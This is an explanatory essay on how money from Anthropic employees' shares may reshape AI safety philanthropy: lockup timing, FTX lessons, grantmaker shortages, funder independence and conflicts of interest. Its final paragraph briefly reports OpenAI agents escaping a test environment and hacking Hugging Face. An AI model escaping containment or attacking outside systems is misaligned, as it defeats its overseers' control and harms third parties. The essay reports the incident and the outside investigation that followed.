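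The record of earlier fortunes is less encouraging. Soskis himself said that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that the wealthy have kept giving around 1% to 1.5% a year, despite very public campaigns to raise that rate. At those rates, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $3.7–5.6 billion a year instead of $37 billion. This comparison is probably too harsh, because the historical rates appear to be shares of people's whole fortunes, while Ransohoff's 10% applies only to money already meant for charity. The same contributor thought her estimate could be far too low or far too high.

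Donor-advised funds could delay the money further, because they have no payout deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that American donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out only about a quarter of it each year. That is still faster than the 10% in the calculation above. If Anthropic's donors matched that rate and their shares held their value, they would distribute more than half of their money within three years. But the rate is an average, so some accounts could pay out almost nothing while others pay out quickly.

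Donors also need time to choose. *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff* reports that some AI company staff get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. It advises charities to stop sending them and to win over advisers whom the donors already trust. A fundraiser replied that cold approaches had worked for her, and that the writer, himself an adviser, was protecting his own position. Both could be right, because a well-aimed email may work for one charity while the combined volume makes donors stop reading.

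The same adviser expected money to reach donor-advised funds in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, which fits the lockup. Most holders must wait up to 180 days from November 18, or until May 17, 2027, although Anthropic's first-quarter results could end the wait sooner. The founders may have to wait until November 18, 2027, for some of their shares. If employees started giving at the full $1.5 billion annual rate the day after the main lockup ends, AI safety groups would receive only about $940 million from them in 2027, and a slower start seems much more likely.

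### The FTX Future Fund

In 2022 the field learned painfully the risk of relying on money that looked certain. The Future Fund, the grantmaking arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, changed expectations almost as soon as it arrived. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* collects warnings from that spring, when people in effective altruism were becoming uneasy about how freely money was flowing. One writer reported applicants boasting that they had only pretended to care about a cause to get a grant. One program was offering $50,000 scholarships with no conditions.

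FTX collapsed that November, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. According to a commenter on the same post, the Future Fund had awarded only about $150–200 million by then, some of it to bioscience companies with no clear link to effective altruism. Grantees also risked losing money they had already received, because a bankrupt company's administrators can sometimes demand recent payments back for its creditors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports AI safety researchers, returned money voluntarily, and the charity group Effective Ventures repaid some as part of a settlement.

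Anthropic's stock is a much sounder asset than FTX's accounts were. It trades publicly, and thousands of people hold the pledged shares, so one person's crime is unlikely to destroy all of it. But they all own the same stock, so a crash would shrink all their gifts at once. It could also affect the existing main funders, since Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit they have not named.

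The practical danger for an AI safety group is hiring too soon. If a group with a $5 million yearly payroll doubled its staff at the start of December 2026, expecting gifts from Anthropic employees, it would need an extra $2.3 million to pay the new people until mid-May, before most of those employees can give their shares. If donors then spent another year choosing charities, it would need $5 million more. Looking for offices, planning new projects and identifying people to hire are much cheaper ways to prepare, and the group can stop if the money never comes.

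### The case for giving first

Donors who already have cash can help address this gap. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Jeff Kaufman (2025) argued that people who share the outlook of Anthropic's likely donors should give before them. He runs a project that looks for new pathogens and knew from experience that organizations need time to grow before they can use large sums well.

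He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or split it evenly between the two years. The choice affects only $100,000, which would raise this year's budget by 9% or next year's by 1%. If a gift does good in proportion to the percentage it adds to the budget, giving that $100,000 now does about nine times as much good.

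Kaufman wrote that this might not work out because Anthropic could fail, the listing could take a long time, or employees could prefer other causes. Only the third risk is still a serious problem for someone deciding in December 2026. When he wrote, prediction market traders expected the listing around June 2027, and press reports suggested a valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed seven months earlier, at five times that valuation.

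His advice was good for AI safety donors in 2025, though mostly because of Coefficient rather than Anthropic employees. Manifund's total for the field more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, before most Anthropic employees could give their listed shares, and Coefficient supplied the largest part of the increase. The advantage of giving in 2026 instead of 2027 looks smaller. If employees add $940 million in 2027 and everyone else gives the same as in 2026, the field's funding will grow by about half. By Kaufman's reasoning, a dollar given in 2026 would then be worth about 1.5 times as much as one given in 2027. The difference could be much larger for groups that are short of money now and likely to attract Anthropic donors later.

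A donor who waits can also invest the money. If total funding will grow by half, waiting is better only for someone who expects to earn more than 50% on the investment in the meantime. The person who guessed 14% assumed that good AI investments could double each year. On that assumption, he calculated that about $7 billion set aside now could pay for AI safety nonprofits until AI surpasses humans, even if their yearly costs grew by 60% a year from $1.5 billion. With an 80% annual return, the same calculation gives nearly $13 billion. He still thought the field was spending too little in 2026. Investing in AI stocks also doesn't make a donor's money grow much relative to the pledges of Anthropic's employees, because a boom that doubles the donor's savings would probably raise the value of those pledges too.

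Before the listing, someone working on AI safety policy made another argument for speed, which is that some things can't be bought later. Students choose careers now, and a new think tank needs years to earn officials' trust. Large funders also tend to expand existing organizations, so the people who fund a group's first year help determine which groups the largest donors can choose from later. The author wanted individuals to make these early, risky grants because good projects often wait three to six months for a large funder's decision.

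The political part of this argument is already weaker because the US midterm elections took place on November 3. It still applies to the 2028 campaign, where the number of donors will matter as well as their wealth. Under the limit of $7,000 per donor cited in the argument, a hundred people can give a total of $700,000 directly to a campaign, while one billionaire can give only $7,000.

Anthropic employees who want to fund AI safety before May can borrow against their future giving, although a fall in the share price could leave them owing more than they planned. They can also arrange a donor swap, in which someone with cash gives to AI safety now and the employee later gives the same amount to that person's favorite cause. A swap gets money to a grantee months earlier, but the person who pays first has to trust the employee to keep the promise.

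## What new donors do to the quality and independence of grants

New money helps only if someone can tell good projects from bad ones, and few people do this work full-time. In March 2026 Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient's AI governance team, estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70–90 when he included program leaders, advisers and people in similar roles. If 30 to 60 people chose all the grants in Manifund's $1.85 billion forecast for 2026, each would be responsible for $31–62 million on average.

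A donor who brings money but no one to evaluate grants makes this shortage worse. Bringing a capable new grantmaker into the field eases it, and may also lead the donor to fund good projects that the existing funders have overlooked.

### The shortage of grantmakers

Besides judging applications, grantmakers look for gaps in the field, recruit people to start organizations and push applicants toward bigger plans. Mendel (2025), in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, described a researcher who asked Coefficient for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave him and a colleague $1 million to try something larger. They founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically proving that software does what it should.

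Work like this takes a lot of staff time. Muehlhauser expected a new Coefficient grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and wrote that when Coefficient makes one fewer hire, the money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals to give its staff more time to create new organizations. Hazell regularly saw promising proposals wait or fail because no one had time to examine them.

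The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, questioned this account in the comments on Muehlhauser's post. SFF recruits temporary evaluators who spend a month or two moving millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. He named five organizations he thought could each use another $10 million.

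Muehlhauser answered that a group can use more money well and still fall below Coefficient's bar, and that his staff can't recheck every grantee's needs every few months. He also expected new hires to spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders, which SFF's evaluators mostly don't do. Alexander's point is strongest for established groups, where a new donor could copy SFF's method without hiring permanent staff, but it offers little help with organizations that don't exist yet.

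In *Closing the LTFF* (2026), the departing head of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted the usual view that a shortage of "evaluator hours" was the main obstacle to spending billions well. He thought the field more urgently needed to notice important ideas that others underrate, and that full-time grantmaking was a poor way to learn this. His fund had relied mainly on people who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations.

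### Evidence on grant quality

Coefficient's technical AI safety team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for over $140 million in 2025, with about three times as many staff. Even then it had only three grant investigators. According to Mendel, the team thinks the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If so, a shortage of good projects did not limit its grants in 2024.

But Mendel was judging his own team's grants, in a post meant to attract job applicants, and he gave no measurements. One commenter thought most of Coefficient's grantmakers didn't understand in detail the hardest technical problems in making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. If so, the team could have applied the same mistaken standard in both years and seen no decline.

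Outside evaluations are scarce. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, reviewed the fund for Giving What We Can, which helps donors choose where to give. He found Longview's process solid and thought its grants could plausibly be highly cost-effective. However, Giving What We Can had started the fund and written its publicity. Townsend also saw only one grant that Longview had thoroughly considered and not funded, and his team had only about ten working days to review each organization.

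Giving What We Can recommended Longview's fund and the Long-Term Future Fund after its 2023 reviews, but both funds are now closing. In 2026 it approached eight possible replacements, including funds outside AI (Giving What We Can, *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, 2026). Only Longview's nuclear weapons fund was available and ready for evaluation. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to a review in early 2027. By the time most Anthropic employees can give their shares, they may therefore have an independent review of one small AI fund, but nobody has announced plans for a similar review of Coefficient or the Frontier AI Fund.

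Rejected applicants also learn little about how funders judge them. Coefficient and Longview both turned down one policy group, whose former head published the funders' emails. The emails contained no scores and few reasons. He wants funders to write down scoring rules, as many other foundations do. He has an obvious grievance, but written scores would help new donors too. Longview already includes numerical predictions when it recommends a grant. If it published how often those predictions came true, donors could judge its advice without seeing confidential details.

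Funders are making decisions faster. Coefficient Giving has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Hazell wrote in a comment, *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers* (2026), that as far as he could tell, AI safety funders in general were demanding less rigor than a year earlier. Faster decisions lose fewer good projects to delay, but they probably also lead funders to support more bad ones.

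### How more funders change the errors

Suppose each of *n* funders independently approves a harmful project with probability *p*. All of them reject it with probability (1−*p*)^*n*, so at least one funds it with probability 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. Adding funders also makes a good project more likely to be funded, because only one has to approve it. The table assumes that each funder has a 10% chance of approving a harmful project and a 50% chance of approving a good one.

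| Independent funders | Chance that someone funds a harmful project | Chance that everyone rejects a good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.1% |

Going from one funder to five gets 47 more of every 100 good projects funded, but also 31 more of every 100 harmful ones. On these numbers, the change is worthwhile if the total harm the harmful projects would do is less than about 1.5 times the total good the good ones would do. Going from five funders to ten adds only three more of every 100 good projects and 24 more of every 100 harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if the potential harm is less than about an eighth of the potential good.

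Less careful funders also make it more likely that a harmful project gets funded. If five funders decide independently and each has a 15% chance of approving the project instead of 10%, the chance that at least one funds it rises from 41% to 56%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined several well-meaning people who could each take an action that would affect everyone. If each follows their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best, because the person who most underestimates the harm is the most likely to go ahead. They proposed a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone. A funder could apply it by consulting others before backing a risky project, or by holding back when most of them have said no.

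The reply *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* quotes the philosophers' concession that history does not clearly support their principle. The table's last column shows why, since a rule that stops lone funders from doing harm also stops them from rescuing good projects that everyone else has rejected.

The unilateralist's curse is a serious problem for only some grants. A useless technical paper wastes its budget and a few researchers' time, but a clumsy lobbying campaign can turn officials against every group working on AI safety. Funders can reduce this risk by sharing facts, without having to agree on which grants to make. Muehlhauser said he knew specific information that made him doubt some of SFF's grantees. If SFF's evaluators had that information, they could avoid some mistakes and still disagree with him on other questions.

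### Shared advisers and shared views

The table counts independent judgements, so five donors who all follow one adviser belong in its first row. If they split between two independent advisers, they have a 19% chance of funding a harmful project and a 25% chance of missing a good one. They are then less likely to fund a harmful project than five independent donors, but much worse at finding good projects that others have missed.

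AI safety funders are far from independent. Townsend saw references to Longview and another funder agreeing on how much each would give to a project, and to funders sharing internal reasoning. Coordinating this way can prevent duplicated work, but it also makes them more likely to reject the same applicants.

People also carry their views from one funder to another. Hazell was leaving Coefficient to work on grantmaking strategy at Astralis. Lowe Lundin, who runs the Transformative AI Fund, previously led Astralis's AI grantmaking. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a program in which Coefficient's Mendel mentors new grantmakers. This eases the staff shortage, but the trainees will probably learn some of Coefficient's assumptions along with its methods. Manifund's table lists 13 funders, but the number of independent judgements among them is surely lower.

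### Inexperienced donors and pooled funds

New donors who decide for themselves would add independent judgements, but not necessarily good ones. Kat Rosqueta, who runs a philanthropy center at the University of Pennsylvania, told Transformer that people who have worked very hard in one part of the tech industry have probably had little time to understand the problems facing communities.

An adviser who has worked with major donors for years warned that applicants often take advantage of them. Some present a project meant to reduce chicken suffering as climate work because the donor cares about the climate. Others ask to meet for advice and then ask for money. AI safety donors could have similar trouble, since few of them can check every technical claim an applicant makes.

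A pooled fund protects donors by putting an experienced grantmaker between them and the applicants. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026) argues that a fund also finds small projects that individual donors miss. Individual donors tend to find groups that have communications staff and established networks, and these groups often need the money least. The new fund will usually make grants of under $150,000 and plans to report on them publicly every quarter.

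Funds can also spread their money across more grants. About 4% of venture capital investments return more than ten times the money invested. If AI safety grants have big successes at the same rate, a donor who makes five grants has an 82% chance of no big successes, while a fund that makes 100 grants has a 2% chance.

The drawback of giving through funds is that a few people again decide which grants to make. In the discussion below the adviser's warning, one participant objected that there are few funds, that the AI ones coordinate heavily, and that sending most donations through them concentrates power in a few dozen people. According to its *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can generally prefers specialist-run pooled funds for work on catastrophic risks, but it has not yet evaluated the Transformative AI Fund. In its announcement, that fund acknowledges that some well-connected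 donors may find better opportunities than a fund would. An Anthropic researcher could reasonably use a fund for policy grants and choose projects directly in a technical field they know well.

### Spreading judgement without new donors

Existing funders can also get more independent opinions by letting more people spend their money. One method is regranting, in which a funder gives several people their own budgets and lets each choose grants. Manifund's regrantors decide independently, can pay grantees within days and must publish their choices. The platform as a whole made 234 grants in 2025, averaging roughly $26,000, but their total of about $6 million was only 1% of the field's money.

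Regranting could also ease the shortage of evaluators. The commenter who criticized Coefficient's technical knowledge had sent it a list of about ten people they would trust to choose grants. Many of those people didn't want to leave their research but were interested in regranting part-time. The FTX Future Fund had a large regranting program, which some people in effective altruism still admire for taking risks. Someone who nearly received one of its grants guessed that this approach also wastes a lot of money.

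SFF and Lightcone Commons use a method called the S-process. As *Closing the LTFF* explains, evaluators rank projects by priority, and each funder decides which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give each. When several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. For example, if one is giving $10 million and another $5 million, they would pay $200,000 and $100,000 toward a $300,000 project. Funders have distributed over $100 million through the S-process.

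The S-process lets evaluators who aren't wealthy direct large sums, and a project can succeed with one strong supporter. But funders still choose which evaluators to trust, and if they all choose the same one, the grants will reflect one person's opinion. Even different evaluators may rely on the same people and repeat a single opinion without realizing it. One SFF recommender, for example, told a rejected policy group that he or she was not a Washington insider and had mainly deferred to people who were.

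### Money from AI company shares

Donors who made their money at AI companies pose a different problem, because they may share financial interests as well as opinions. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, suspects that Anthropic employees will give little to groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which want to halt the development of more powerful AI. PauseAI US's director, Holly Elmore, has already accused Coefficient of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason.

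People can have this kind of bias in good faith. Most people who join Anthropic presumably think it is better to build advanced AI carefully than to leave it to others, so many of them will honestly see a campaign to stop building it as a mistake. The campaign doesn't get their money, whether or not their reasons are sincere.

The conflict is sharper for organizations that examine AI companies. Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy and co-founded Open Philanthropy, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become "a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. An honest reviewer could still hesitate to publish something that would lower the value of its donors' shares. The public might also dismiss a favorable review as paid for by Anthropic's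 shareholders.

One critic of these ties says that if he is right, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of AI safety funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The first prediction could come true quickly. The rough figure of $1.5 billion a year from Anthropic employees would be 45% of the total if everyone else kept giving what Manifund expects for 2026. If only 5% of employees' donations went to AI safety, the share would be about 16%. The second would be better evidence of bias, but a group can also grow slowly because its work is poor.

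Grantees differ in how they handle money from AI companies and their staff. METR, which evaluates the risks of advanced AI models, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. METR said it has generally been stricter than this in practice and has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on gifts from employees of those companies when Transformer asked in early 2026.

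METR's and Epoch's policies differ partly because their work differs. A company's decision to release a model can depend on METR's findings, while Epoch mostly publishes data on AI progress. Still, Epoch's tests influence how people compare companies' models, so it has a conflict to manage too. Pooled funds complicate all these policies, because a group that refuses a gift from an Anthropic employee could receive the same money through a fund. An effective policy has to specify whether it covers donations made through funds.

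Dependence on AI share prices is a particular problem for groups that examine AI companies. TNW called independent scrutiny of AI companies "a derivative of frontier AI valuations" and warned that budgets for it could shrink just when it is needed most. If a watchdog gets half its income from donors who hold AI shares, and those donors cut their giving in proportion to a 50% fall in share prices, it loses a quarter of its budget. If a serious accident caused the fall, scrutiny would become more urgent, but if disappointing progress in AI caused it, scrutiny might become less so.

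Supporters of this money reply that AI company employees know the field better than almost any other donors. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher who has harshly criticized effective altruism, told Transformer that he would be "very enthusiastic" about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry. But he doubted that people could resist the industry's competitive pressures unless all companies were held accountable. Technical knowledge helps donors recognize good research, but it does little to remove a financial interest in the results.

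Employees also don't always agree with their employer, and some might fund its critics. By early 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four candidates, including two who favor AI safety regulation. The company also backed those two through a $20 million gift to a political group. The donations show that employees will fund candidates who favor some kinds of regulation, but not that they will do so when Anthropic opposes the regulation.

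Grantees can refuse the money, as METR has done, but only if someone else will pay for the work. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood had received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient the previous November, so it didn't need money from OpenAI or its employees to do the work.
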